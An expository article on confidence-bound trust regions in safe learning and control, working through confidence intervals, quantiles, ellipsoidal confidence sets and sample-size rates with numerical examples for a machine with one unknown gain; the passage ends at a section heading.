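# Confidence-bound trust regions that shrink with sample size in safe learning and control

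## Estimation error, trust regions and safe exploration

Safe learning studies learners that must respect a safety limit while still finding out how the system they act on behaves. The learner may be a control program or a reinforcement-learning agent, which improves by trial and error. In one family of methods, based on confidence bounds, the learner computes how far its estimates may be from the true values and takes only actions that would be safe for every value within that margin. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, so the learner can usually choose from more actions.

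A machine with one unknown number illustrates the idea. The learner sets an input u ≥ 0, and the machine produces an output with mean θu, where the gain θ is positive and unknown. Output is valuable, but its mean must not exceed a limit c. (If θu equals c, noise will push roughly half of the individual outputs over the limit, so keeping every output below it would require a further margin.) The best input is u = c/θ, but the learner doesn't know θ and has to estimate it from measurements.

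Suppose it runs the machine n times at the same input u₀ and divides each output by u₀. Each quotient is a measurement of θ with some random error, whose standard deviation we can call σ. The average of the n quotients is the estimate, θ̂. Another n runs would give a slightly different average, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over such repetitions. For n independent measurements it equals σ/√n. Around the estimate the learner draws an interval from θ̂ − r_n to θ̂ + r_n, where

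r_n = z_0.975 · σ/√n.

The factor z_0.975, about 1.96, is a normal quantile. A standard normal variable falls below z_p with probability p, so it lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with probability 95 per cent. The interval is a 95 per cent confidence interval, and its half-width r_n is the radius. With several unknown parameters, the interval becomes a region. The general term for both is a confidence set, which contains the parameter values that are plausible given the data at a stated confidence level.

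### What the 95 per cent refers to

Calling the values in a confidence interval "plausible" is imprecise. Jerzy Neyman, who laid out the theory in the 1930s, defined a confidence interval by the procedure that produces it, which must cover the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, whatever that value is. Once computed, a particular interval either contains the true value or misses it. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the term "fundamental confidence fallacy" for the belief that a particular 95 per cent interval has a 95 per cent chance of being right. They illustrate it with a deliberately silly procedure that draws two observations from a continuous distribution and reports the whole real line if the first is larger and the empty set otherwise. This is a valid 50 per cent procedure, yet anyone who sees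 the result knows whether it covers the true value.

A less contrived case can arise with the machine. Suppose its engineers know that θ cannot exceed some value θ_max, and an unlucky run of measurements puts the whole interval above θ_max. The engineers then know that this interval does not contain θ, even though 95% of the intervals the procedure produces do. Misreadings of this kind are common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, reports them in every population investigated, including people with long experience.

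The width of an interval can also mislead. In another example from Morey and colleagues, two researchers randomly split the data of 50 participants into two halves of 25 and compute separate intervals for the mean, 52 ± 2 and 53 ± 4. The first looks twice as precise, but the halves are the same size, so the pooled mean is 52.5, the plain average of the two estimates. The widths differ because each researcher had to estimate σ from a small sample. This is more dangerous for the machine than for a scientist, because a short interval permits a larger input, and the interval may be short only by chance.

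In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that a 95 per cent confidence interval has its stated coverage only if the whole statistical model is correct, including its assumptions about how people collected the data and which results they chose to present. Those assumptions are clearly harder to satisfy when a learner picks its next input based on its last results.

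A confidence interval can still serve as a rule for acting: its user decides, in a phrase Morey and colleagues quote from Neyman, "to behave as if we actually knew" that the true value lies inside it. Morey and colleagues object that this gives little guidance about what to believe. But the rule suits a safe learner rather well, because the learner needs a policy with a controlled error rate more than it needs a belief about θ.

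### Safe exploration

The learner must know that u₀ is safe before running the machine there to take measurements. Only the zero input is safe for every possible θ, but the mean output at zero is zero whatever θ is, so measurements there give no information about θ. Any nonzero input would give some information, but it could break the limit if θ is large enough.

Larger inputs are more informative but also more dangerous. If the noise in the output has a fixed standard deviation s, dividing the output by the input u₀ gives an estimate whose noise has standard deviation σ = s/u₀. Doubling the input therefore halves the standard error, as would quadrupling the number of runs.

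Safe exploration means learning about a system by acting on it while staying within the safety limit, both during and after the learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described it as arguably the most studied problem on its list and explained why ordinary exploration methods don't help. Some choose actions at random, and others assume that untried actions are good until they turn out not to be. A method of the second kind would go straight to the largest input available on the machine. Engineers often use a fixed override instead, such as a collision-avoidance manoeuvre for a robot helicopter that comes too near the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand.

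Definitions differ mainly in how much the learner knows. In the island task of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, an agent must reach a goal without touching water, even during training, and at every step it is told its distance to the nearest water cell. The machine's learner isn't given its distance to the limit. It knows c, but how close a new input would bring it to c depends on θ. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, require every intermediate policy to be safe, where a policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. They also don't allow the learner to avoid a violation by halting just before it happens. For example, switching off the controller of a car on a motorway does not make the car safe.

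*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) notes that an agent with no information about its system cannot ensure zero violations with high probability, and therefore assumes that the agent has a safe baseline policy. For the machine, the engineers' bound θ_max provides such a baseline. Any input up to c/θ_max keeps the mean output within the limit for every gain the engineers consider possible, so u₀ = c/θ_max is a known safe action from which exploration can begin.

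According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), papers that guarantee zero violations generally assume that the baseline meets the constraint with a known amount of slack, and that the violation on any one step is bounded. The learner can use this slack to explore. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), when there is still too little data, the algorithm plays a cautious action with a random perturbation added. The perturbation is small enough to keep the action within the constraint, and over time the perturbations cover every direction.

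The learner works outward from the starting point. *ActSafe* (2024), a reinforcement-learning method, begins with policies from an initial safe set and favours those whose consequences are most uncertain. It uses what it learns to infer that some policies outside the set are also safe. Yang and colleagues describe the same loop in general terms. Data come only from inside the safe zone. As they make the model less uncertain, the zone can grow and supply data over a wider area.

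The loop depends on an assumption that lets the learner use data from places it has visited to predict what will happen in places it has not. For the machine, this assumption is linearity, meaning that the same θ governs the output at u₀ and at 2u₀. For nonlinear systems it is usually some form of continuity, and Yang and colleagues argue that without such an assumption the safe zone could never grow beyond what the prior model already allowed. If the assumption is false, a learner can measure precisely inside the zone and still be wrong about the first step outside it.

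### Three objects called trust regions

The name "trust region" can refer to any of three objects in this field, and they respond to new data in different ways.

One is the confidence set for θ, a set of parameter values. Here it is the interval from θ̂ − r_n to θ̂ + r_n, which shrinks as n grows.

Another is the permitted set, which consists of actions. An input belongs to it if it would be safe for every gain in the confidence set, that is, if vu ≤ c for every v between θ̂ − r_n and θ̂ + r_n. Since u is not negative, the largest gain is the worst case, and the condition reduces to

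u ≤ c/(θ̂ + r_n).

As the radius falls, this ceiling rises towards c/θ, the input that a fully informed learner would choose. The ceiling can still fall at some steps, when new measurements raise θ̂ by more than r_n decreases. The known safe action always remains available because it depends on θ_max, not on the data.

If the learner runs the machine at the ceiling, the machine breaks the limit exactly when θ lies above the top of the interval. When the interval's assumptions hold, this happens in 2.5 per cent of repetitions, half of the 5 per cent in which the interval misses θ. The confidence level alone does not determine the size of the overshoot.

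*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) uses the same construction in many dimensions. Each action is a vector x with loss μᵀx plus noise, where the vector μ is unknown. Safety requires μᵀBx ≤ c, where the learner knows the matrix B and the number c. The machine's limit is the one-dimensional case with B = 1. The paper assumes that μ has length at most S, so any action for which Bx has length at most c/S is safe from the outset, just as any input up to c/θ_max is safe on the machine. Its algorithm, Safe-LUCB, picks random actions from this starting set and uses the results to compute a confidence set C for μ. From then on, it chooses only actions x that satisfy vᵀBx ≤ c for every v in C.

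The permitted actions therefore form a conservative inner approximation of the set of truly safe actions. The tightness of this approximation depends on the size of the confidence set. *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set* (2023) shows that it also depends on the shapes of the constraint and of the set of available actions.

The third object, the trust region, comes from numerical optimisation and is much older. *Recent advances in trust region algorithms* (Yuan, 2015) traces it to Levenberg's method for least-squares problems, which damps each step to keep it from becoming too long and which Morrison and Marquardt later rediscovered. Powell, Fletcher and others developed the idea, which Fletcher called the "restricted step method", and a survey by Moré made "trust region" the standard name.

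A trust-region algorithm minimises a function f by building a simple model of it around the current point, usually a quadratic one, and minimising the model within a ball of radius Δ. It then computes f at the proposed point and forms the ratio

ρ = (actual decrease in f) / (decrease predicted by the model).

*Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (Rieussec and Bastin, 2026) sets out a basic algorithm that uses the ratio of the actual decrease in f to the decrease the model predicted. If the ratio is below a threshold, the algorithm rejects the step and reduces the trust-region radius Δ. When the model predicts well, Δ can grow. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the model predicts a decrease of 10. If f falls by 9, the ratio is 0.9 and the algorithm accepts the step. If f falls by only 1, the ratio is 0.1, so the algorithm goes back and tries a shorter step.

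Yuan writes that a larger radius shows more confidence in the model, using "confidence" in its everyday sense, not its statistical one. In the classical method, Δ does not depend on sample size and has no probability attached to it. Near a minimum it can stay well above zero, which allows the long steps that make the method fast. The step limit also does not prevent harm from a bad trial point, because the algorithm has to evaluate f there before it can reject the point. This wastes one evaluation on a computer, but on a physical machine the evaluation would cause the accident.

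Confidence-based safe learning studies how quickly the confidence set shrinks and how much the permitted set grows as a result. The step limit becomes relevant when the local model is estimated from noisy samples, as in simulation, much of machine learning, and reinforcement-learning methods that cap how far one update may change a policy. The ratio ρ then compares a predicted decrease with an observed decrease that may be mostly noise.

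Chen, Menickelly and Scheinberg (2015), in *Stochastic Optimization Using a Trust-Region Method and Random Models*, work out how many samples this takes. Within a ball of radius Δ, a smooth function departs from its linear approximation by an amount of order Δ², so the error from noise must be no larger than some multiple κΔ². Averaging N evaluations whose noise has variance at most V leaves a variance of at most V/N. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any noise of finite variance, the error then exceeds κΔ² with probability at most V/(Nκ²Δ⁴). To keep that probability below q, it is enough to take

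N ≥ V/(qκ²Δ⁴).

Halving the radius multiplies the number of samples required by sixteen. The algorithm also chooses its radius first and must then collect enough samples to justify it, whereas in the machine the sample size determines the radius.

Later work has reduced the number of samples needed. Ding, Rinaldi and Vicente (2025), in *Sequential test sampling for stochastic derivative-free optimization*, replace the fixed sample size with a test that stops sampling as soon as the evidence for or against a step is clear. With normal noise and a true decrease of order Δ, the expected sample size falls from order Δ⁻⁴ to order Δ⁻³, but the rate does not improve when the decrease is only of order Δ². Dzahini, Shashaani and Cartis (2026), in *Sample complexity and scalability of adaptive-sampling trust-region methods*, set the sample size from the variance measured during the run, so the user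 need not know the noise level in advance. Their algorithms also use the same random draws at both points being compared, so much of the noise cancels in the difference.

These optimisers can recover from occasional large model errors. The method of Chen and colleagues still converges if its model is badly wrong in a fixed fraction of iterations, provided the fraction is small enough, because later steps repair the damage. When a safety limit must hold at every step, later steps cannot undo a violation, so a safe learner has to control the chance of error over the whole run.

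## Deriving the radius from a normal quantile

Suppose the machine's n measurements are independent and each is normal with mean θ and standard deviation σ. Their average θ̂ is then also normal, with mean θ and standard deviation σ/√n. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

Z = (θ̂ − θ)√n/σ,

which has a standard normal distribution whatever θ, σ and n are. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a pivot. It lets one table of normal quantiles serve every machine and every sample size.

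To get from the pivot to a bound on θ, start with the definition of the quantile. A standard normal variable exceeds −z_p with probability p, so with probability p

(θ̂ − θ)√n/σ ≥ −z_p.

Multiplying both sides by σ/√n gives θ̂ − θ ≥ −z_p σ/√n, and moving the terms around gives

θ ≤ θ̂ + r_n, where r_n = z_p σ/√n.

Each line describes the same event, so the probability is still p. The same steps with the sign reversed give the lower bound θ ≥ θ̂ − r_n, also with probability p.

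### One-sided and two-sided quantiles

Each bound fails with probability 1 − p. For both bounds to hold together with 95 per cent confidence, the learner must split the 5 per cent failure probability equally between them and use z_0.975 = 1.96. If the learner needs only one bound, that bound can fail with the full 5 per cent probability, so z_0.95 = 1.645 is enough. This gives a one-sided interval, which the manual for the statistics package Stata defines as an interval with one infinite limit.

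The machine uses only the upper bound, so only half of the 5 per cent error probability in the previous section's two-sided interval applies. If the engineers accept the full 5 per cent on that side, they can use 1.645 instead of 1.96 and reach the same radius with about 30 per cent fewer measurements.

In other problems, the danger is that a value falls too low. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly picks an action and sees a noisy reward. The learner's expected reward must never fall below a threshold. Their algorithm plays the action that looks best only if a lower confidence bound on its expected reward is above the threshold.

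A two-sided quantile is necessary when errors in both directions do harm. Suppose the machine's mean output must be between 8 and 10 once production starts. An input u is then acceptable only if (θ̂ + r_n)u ≤ 10 and (θ̂ − r_n)u ≥ 8. Such an input exists only when r_n is at most θ̂/9. With θ̂ = 2 and σ = 1, reaching that radius takes 78 measurements, and until then the permitted set is empty.

### The machine in numbers

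In the machine example with only an upper limit, c = 10, suppose the engineers know that θ is at most 10. An input of 1 is therefore known to be safe. The learner runs the machine n times at this input, so each output is a measurement of θ. Let σ = 1, and suppose the average is θ̂ = 2. With the one-sided 95 per cent quantile, the ceiling on the input is 10/(2 + r_n). If θ were known to be 2, the ceiling would be 5.

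| Measurements n | Radius r_n | Largest permitted input | Gap to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.329 | 4.29 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.164 | 4.62 | 0.38 |
| 400 | 0.082 | 4.80 | 0.20 |

Quadrupling the sample halves the radius exactly and the gap almost exactly. The gap is

c/θ̂ − c/(θ̂ + r_n) = c·r_n / (θ̂(θ̂ + r_n)),

and once r_n is small compared with θ̂, this is close to (c/θ̂²)·r_n, or 2.5 r_n here. The permitted set therefore approaches its final size at about the rate at which the confidence set shrinks. Most of the gain comes early. The first 25 runs raise the ceiling from 1 to 4.29, and the next 375 add only 0.51. A ceiling of 4.9 would take about 1,600 runs.

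The table holds θ̂ at 2 to isolate the effect of sample size, but in practice θ̂ would vary too. At n = 25 its standard error is 0.2. An estimate of 1.8 would put the ceiling at 4.70, and an estimate of 2.2 would put it at 3.95.

### Student's t when σ is unknown

The learner rarely knows σ. If it puts an estimate σ̂ from the same data in place of σ, the pivot is no longer normal, because σ̂ varies from sample to sample as well. William Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery who had to work with small samples, published the correct distribution in 1908 under the name "Student". As the course text *Confidence Intervals and Bounds When σ is Unknown* sets out, the derivation goes through as before with a quantile of Student's t distribution instead of z:

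r_n = t_{p, n−1} · σ̂/√n.

The subscript n − 1 is the number of degrees of freedom. The t distribution has heavier tails than the normal, so its quantiles are larger, but the difference shrinks quickly as n grows. NIST's *Reference Tables* (2019) gives the one-sided 95 per cent value as 1.812 for 10 degrees of freedom, 1.708 for 25 and 1.645 as the number goes to infinity. Fresno State's *t table* gives 1.660 for 100. A learner that used 1.645 with 11 measurements would break the limit in about 6.5 per cent of repetitions instead of 5.

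The t quantile corrects the error rate over all repetitions, but σ̂ may still be too small in any one of them. With 26 measurements, σ̂ is 0.8σ or less about one time in twelve. At exactly 0.8σ, the radius is only 0.8 × 1.708 = 1.37 true standard errors, and the chance of breaking the limit is 8.6 per cent. Samples with a large σ̂ offset this on average.

### Parameter error and noise in the next outcome

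The derivation above concerns the mean output θu. An individual output is θu + ε, where ε is fresh noise, here with standard deviation 1. If θ is 2 and the learner uses the ceiling for n = 400, the mean output is 9.6, but about 35 per cent of individual outputs exceed 10.

Suppose the engineers instead want each output to stay within the limit with 95 per cent probability. A requirement of this form is a chance constraint. If the learner knew θ, it would need a margin of 1.645 standard deviations of the noise, so that θu + 1.645 ≤ 10. With θ = 2 the largest input is 4.18. A learner that has to estimate θ needs both margins:

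(θ̂ + r_n)u + 1.645 ≤ 10.

| Measurements n | Margin for error in θ, r_n·u | Margin for noise | Largest permitted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.18 | 1.645 | 3.59 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.645 | 3.86 |
| 400 | 0.33 | 1.645 | 4.01 |
| θ known | 0 | 1.645 | 4.18 |

The same quantile appears twice, but the learner multiplies it by a standard error only in the margin for θ. More data reduce the learner's uncertainty about θ but not the noise in the machine. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) separates the two probabilities in the same way for a controller. The probability that the controller's estimates from data are wrong falls as the number of recorded trajectories rises, while the safety level determined by the process noise stays the same. *Rate-Optimal Regret* (2026), a paper on learning to control a system within limits, also makes this distinction, using a noise quantile alongside a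 pessimistic set for the parameter error.

An output can exceed 10 only if θ is above θ̂ + r_n or the noise is above 1.645. Each event has probability 5 per cent, so by the union bound the chance that at least one happens is at most 10 per cent, whether or not they are independent. To bring the total down to 5 per cent, the learner can allow 2.5 per cent for each event and replace 1.645 with 1.96 in both the radius and the noise bound. This lowers the ceiling to 3.36 for n = 25 and 3.83 for n = 400.

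The split need not be equal. With 1 per cent for θ and 4 per cent for the noise, the ceiling is 3.35 at 25 measurements and 3.90 at 400. Compared with an equal split, this makes almost no difference at 25 measurements but raises the ceiling at 400, because a stricter quantile for θ lowers the ceiling only slightly once the standard error is small.

The union bound is cautious. At the ceiling of 3.59, with a true gain of 2, the actual frequency of overshoots is about 1 per cent, because an unusually large error in one term usually fits inside the unused margin for the other. A prediction interval avoids this waste by adding variances instead of margins. Its condition is

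θ̂u + 1.645·√(1 + u²/n) ≤ 10,

which allows inputs up to 3.95 at n = 25, with a total risk of roughly 5 per cent.

But the 5 per cent is an average over many learners, each of which learns and then runs the machine once. A real learner may run the machine thousands of times on the same estimate. The noise is new each time but the error in θ̂ stays the same, so a learner with a bad estimate would overshoot in far more than 5 per cent of those runs. Separate margins are more useful here because they ensure that, in at least 95 per cent of learning series, every later run has at most a 5 per cent chance of overshooting. Statisticians call this type of bound a tolerance limit.

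The margins a method includes determine what its guarantee covers. Khezeli and Bitar constrain only the expected reward, so their algorithm needs no noise margin. They suggest applying it to clinical trials, where the reward is a patient's response to a mixture of treatments. Their constraint would keep the expected response close to that of the best known treatment, but individual patients could still do much worse.

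### Confidence sets for several parameters

Now let θ be a vector of d unknown numbers. Suppose each measurement is a normal vector with mean θ and covariance matrix Σ, whose entries are the variances of the separate errors and the covariances between them. The average θ̂ of n independent measurements has covariance Σ/n. Multiplying the error by √n·Σ^(−1/2), the matrix counterpart of dividing by a standard error, gives d independent standard normal variables. The sum of their squares is

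n(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ̂ − θ),

and it has a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. Let q be the 95 per cent quantile of that distribution. The confidence set then consists of all vectors v with

(v − θ̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − θ̂) ≤ r_n², where r_n = √(q/n).

This is an ellipsoid around θ̂, long in the directions where the measurements are noisy and short where they are precise. The multiplier of 1/√n is √q, which is 1.96 for d = 1, where the ellipsoid is the two-sided interval. It rises to 3.33 for d = 5 (q = 11.07) and 8.22 for d = 50. The radius grows roughly as √d because the region has to cover the errors in all d parameters at once.

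A simpler set is the Bonferroni box, which applies the union bound to the coordinates. The learner computes a separate interval for each of the d parameters, with an error probability of 0.05/d. For d = 5, each interval has 99 per cent confidence and a half-width of 2.576 standard errors.

Along a single coordinate, the box is therefore narrower than the ellipsoid, which extends 3.33 standard errors. But at a corner of the box, every parameter is at its extreme. If the errors are independent and equally large, a corner is 2.576 × √5 = 5.76 standard errors from the centre. So the box suits limits on single parameters, and the ellipsoid limits on sums of many parameters.

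The same splitting works for several limits. In *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints*, Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019) consider m linear limits with unknown coefficients. They build an ellipsoid for each limit with an error probability of δ/m, so all m ellipsoids hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

When Σ itself comes from the data, the chi-square quantile is too small, for the same reason that z is too small in one dimension. Harold Hotelling's T² distribution takes the place of Student's t. The learner replaces Σ with the sample covariance matrix and q with

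d(n − 1)/(n − d) · F,

where F is the 95 per cent quantile of the F distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom. For d = 1 this is the square of the t quantile. For d = 5 the multiplier of 1/√n is 4.03 at n = 25 and 3.47 at n = 100, against 3.33 when the learner knows Σ. At n = 6 it is about 76, because a 5 × 5 covariance matrix has 15 separate entries and six measurements barely determine them. With n ≤ d the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so there is no such ellipsoid at all.

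The penalty is smaller when the learner knows Σ up to a scale factor, as in linear regression with known inputs and noise of constant but unknown variance. The multiplier is then √(dF), or 3.68 for five parameters and 25 measurements.

### The worst case over an ellipsoid

A safety limit usually applies to a function of θ rather than θ itself. For example, a machine with several inputs might have mean output aᵀθ, where the vector a lists the inputs. The learner then needs the largest value of aᵀv over all v in the ellipsoid.

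Every v in the ellipsoid has the form θ̂ + Σ^(1/2)w for some vector w of length at most r, where r is short for r_n. Substituting gives

aᵀv = aᵀθ̂ + (Σ^(1/2)a)ᵀw.

The first term is constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second is at most the length of Σ^(1/2)a times the length of w, and it reaches this value when w has length r and points along Σ^(1/2)a. Since the squared length of Σ^(1/2)a is aᵀΣa, the worst case is

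aᵀθ̂ + r√(aᵀΣa).

The learner can thus check infinitely many plausible parameters with one formula. In *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization*, Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021) use a Lagrange multiplier for the ellipsoid to derive the same formula for a minimum, with a minus sign on the second term. The learner in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* also needs the minimum, because an action counts as safe if its lowest plausible reward is at least a fixed share of the baseline's.

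The formula came to safe learning from robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that stay feasible for every value of the uncertain data in a given set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, showed that a linear program with ellipsoidal uncertainty becomes a conic quadratic program, a convex problem that computers can solve efficiently. A learner can therefore test a single action or search the whole permitted set for the best one.

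Suppose a machine has two inputs with estimated gains of 2 and 1, based on 100 measurements whose errors in each gain have unit variance. The limit is again 10, and the proposed action sets both inputs to 3, giving an estimated mean output of 9. The chi-square multiplier for two parameters is 2.45, so r = 0.245. If the two errors are uncorrelated, aᵀΣa = 18 and the worst case is 9 + 0.245 × √18 = 10.04, so the learner must reject the action. If their correlation is −0.5, aᵀΣa falls to 9 and the worst case is 9.73, so the action is safe.

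This negative correlation arises when the test runs raise and lower both inputs together. Such runs measure the sum of the gains well but their difference poorly, and the effect of an action with equal inputs depends only on the sum. The Bonferroni box ignores correlation, so its worst case is 10.34 in both situations, which rules the action out.

Usmanova and colleagues rewrite the worst case to show how it depends on where the data lie. For an action x after N measurements, the margin is proportional to

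√(1/N + (x − x̄)ᵀR(x − x̄)),

where x̄ is the average of the tested points and R is a matrix that becomes smaller as the tests spread out. The margin is smallest at x̄ and grows with distance from it. A learner that collects all its data in one small region will have a small margin there and a large one elsewhere.

The ellipsoid is useful even when the learner cares about only one limit, because its bound holds for every action a at once and the learner picks its action after seeing the data. A search for the largest permitted action tends to select actions whose effects were underestimated by chance. If the learner had fixed a before seeing the data, it could treat aᵀθ as a single unknown number and use aᵀθ̂ + 1.645·√(aᵀΣa/n), which gives 9.49 instead of 9.73 in the two-input machine with negative correlation. The original machine did not need an ellipsoid because all its inputs lie along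 one direction, so if θ is below θ̂ + r_n, every input up to the ceiling is safe.

### A radius without the normal assumption

The chi-square radius is exact only if θ̂ is normal. There is a finite-sample alternative for sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with a stated variance. Formally, a variable ω with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if

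E[exp(sω)] ≤ exp(s²σ²/2) for every real s.

Normal noise with variance σ² satisfies this with equality, and any mean-zero noise that stays within an interval of length 2σ satisfies it with an inequality.

Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, bound the squared length of a vector with sub-Gaussian noise in every direction. For d dimensions and variance proxy 1, it exceeds d + 2√(dt) + 2t with probability at most e^(−t). Averaging n independent vectors divides the variance proxy by n. Setting t = log(1/α), so that e^(−t) equals the permitted error probability α, gives the radius in Queeney and colleagues:

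R_n² = (d + 2√(d·log(1/α)) + 2·log(1/α))/n.

The confidence set is the same ellipsoid as before, with σR_n in place of r_n. Here σ² is now the variance proxy of the standardised errors Σ^(−1/2)(measurement − θ). The worst-case formula is unchanged. For d = 5, α = 0.05 and σ = 1, the sum in brackets is 18.73 and the multiplier of 1/√n is 4.33, compared with 3.33 from the chi-square quantile. The learner therefore needs about 69 per cent more data to reach the same radius.

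The multiplier is 4.33 rather than 3.33 because a convenient formula replaces the exact quantile, not because the noise may be non-normal. Hsu and colleagues show that their inequality for sub-Gaussian vectors has the same constants as a standard one for normal vectors, which rests on a chi-square tail bound by Laurent and Massart. The formula would therefore give 4.33 for normal noise too. The excess matters less in high dimensions. The formula gives 3.23 against an exact 1.96 for one parameter, and 8.97 against 8.22 for fifty.

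The formula holds at every sample size, but the learner must still know Σ and the variance proxy, or have safe upper bounds on them. It also needs independent measurements. Usmanova and colleagues allow the chi-square quantile only when the noise is normal and the learner fixes its test points beforehand. Their algorithm chooses new test points in the light of earlier results, so they use a more general radius, whose multiplier is the larger of

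√(128d·log N·log(N²/δ)) and (8/3)·log(N²/δ).

With d = 5, N = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is about 190. The corresponding chi-square multiplier would be 3.55 for six parameters, because the limit is also unknown. Later bounds for data the learner chooses as it goes are much tighter, but the example shows how far two valid radii for the same data can differ.

A loose radius is safe but can make a controller useless. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares three error bounds in the same safe controller, each with a permitted failure probability of 0.001. Kernel regression estimates a whole unknown function, and the controller subtracts the error bound from this estimate before checking the safety constraint. An older bound by Abbasi-Yadkori gave the lowest success rate of the three. Fiedler and colleagues' bound has a scaling factor that grows roughly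 as √t over t steps, which can cancel a standard error that falls as 1/√t. The permitted set then stops growing however much data the learner collects.

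## Why the square root of the sample size, and when another rate applies

The square root arises because independent errors partly cancel when averaged. Variances of independent quantities add, so if each of n measurements has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n and standard error σ/√n. This holds whenever the errors are independent and have finite variance, even if they are not normally distributed. If all n errors were equal, none would cancel, and the average would be no more accurate than one measurement.

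In ordinary models, no cleverer way of combining the measurements improves the rate. To see why, let p(y; θ) be the probability density of one measurement y. The derivative of log p with respect to θ is the score. It has mean zero, and its variance I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply one measurement distinguishes nearby values of θ. The scores of independent measurements add, so the total score S has variance nI. An unbiased estimator satisfies E[θ̂] = θ for every θ, and differentiating both sides gives E[θ̂S] = 1. Since S has mean zero, the covariance of θ̂ and S is 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

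1 ≤ Var(θ̂) · nI.

The standard error is therefore at least 1/√(nI), which is the Cramér–Rao bound. For normal measurements the score is (y − θ)/σ², so I = 1/σ² and the bound is σ/√n, which the average attains. The differentiation step assumes, among other things, that the range of possible measurements does not depend on θ. If the range does depend on θ, an estimator can converge faster than 1/√n.

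### A radius that shrinks at the wrong rate

Suppose the machine's engineers choose a schedule r_n = k·n^(−a) for the radius before they collect any data. The interval covers θ when the pivot Z lies between −r_n√n/σ and r_n√n/σ, so

coverage = 2Φ(k·n^(1/2−a)/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The sample size drops out only when a = 1/2. The table uses k = 1.96σ, which gives 95 per cent coverage at n = 1 for every exponent.

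| Measurements n | a = 1: radius, coverage | a = 1/2: radius, coverage | a = 1/4: radius, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.123σ, 38% | 0.490σ, 95% | 0.980σ, 99.99% |
| 100 | 0.0196σ, 15.5% | 0.196σ, 95% | 0.620σ, over 99.9999% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002σ, 1.6% | 0.0196σ, 95% | 0.196σ, almost 100% |

With a = 1, the interval shrinks faster than the error in its centre, θ̂. The machine breaks its limit in 42 per cent of learning series at n = 100 and in nearly half at much larger n, where the learner in effect treats its estimate as exact. The overshoots become smaller, because the error in θ̂ still falls as 1/√n, but they stay frequent. A larger k only postpones the problem. With k = 19.6σ, coverage is 95 per cent at n = 100 and falls as n grows.

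With any a below 1/2, coverage tends to 1 and the learner gives up output for safety it already has. If θ̂ = 2 and σ = 1, the schedule with a = 1/4 allows an input of 4.55 after 10,000 runs, compared with 4.95 under the square-root rule. Bringing its radius down to 0.0196 would take 100 million runs. (A learner that checks its bound after every run does need a multiplier that grows with n, but only logarithmically or more slowly.)

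### Counting information instead of samples

The rate 1/√n holds for the machine because every run at u₀ adds the same amount of information. Once the inputs vary, the learner has to count information rather than runs. In linear regression, each measurement is y_t = x_tᵀθ plus noise with standard deviation s, where x_t is the vector of inputs. The information matrix is

V_n = x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ.

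With normal noise and inputs chosen in advance, V_n/s² is the Fisher information, and the least-squares estimate has covariance s²V_n⁻¹. The radius for the effect xᵀθ of an action x is then

z_p · s · √(xᵀV_n⁻¹x).

For the one-input machine, V_n is just the sum of the squared inputs, so four runs at input 5 are worth as much as a hundred at input 1. This speeds up learning as the permitted set grows. In the earlier example with s = 1, 25 runs at input 1 raised the ceiling to 4.29. Another 25 runs at that ceiling add 25 × 4.29² = 460 to V_n and bring the radius to 0.075, which is smaller than the 0.082 that took 400 runs at input 1. (The learner picked the second input after seeing the first results, so the normal quantile is only approximate here.)

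With several parameters, the radius can shrink quickly in one direction and not at all in another. Over all actions of length 1, the largest radius is z_p·s/√λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of V_n. In *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021), Farokhi, Leong and colleagues design a safety filter, which changes a controller's proposed action as little as possible while keeping the next state within its limits. Their filter uses constraint tightening, which makes each limit stricter by a margin. The part of the margin that covers model error is proportional to 1/√λ_min, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also add a multiple of the identity matrix to V_n, which keeps the margin finite before the data cover every direction, but the engineers must then know an upper bound on the size of the parameters.

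The square-root rate returns if λ_min grows in proportion to n. Persistent excitation guarantees this. It requires that, for some window length T₀ and constant α > 0, the sum of the outer products over any T₀ consecutive steps has smallest eigenvalue at least α. The first n steps contain ⌊n/T₀⌋ complete windows, so λ_min is at least α⌊n/T₀⌋ and the worst radius falls as 1/√n.

### When a learner stops varying its inputs

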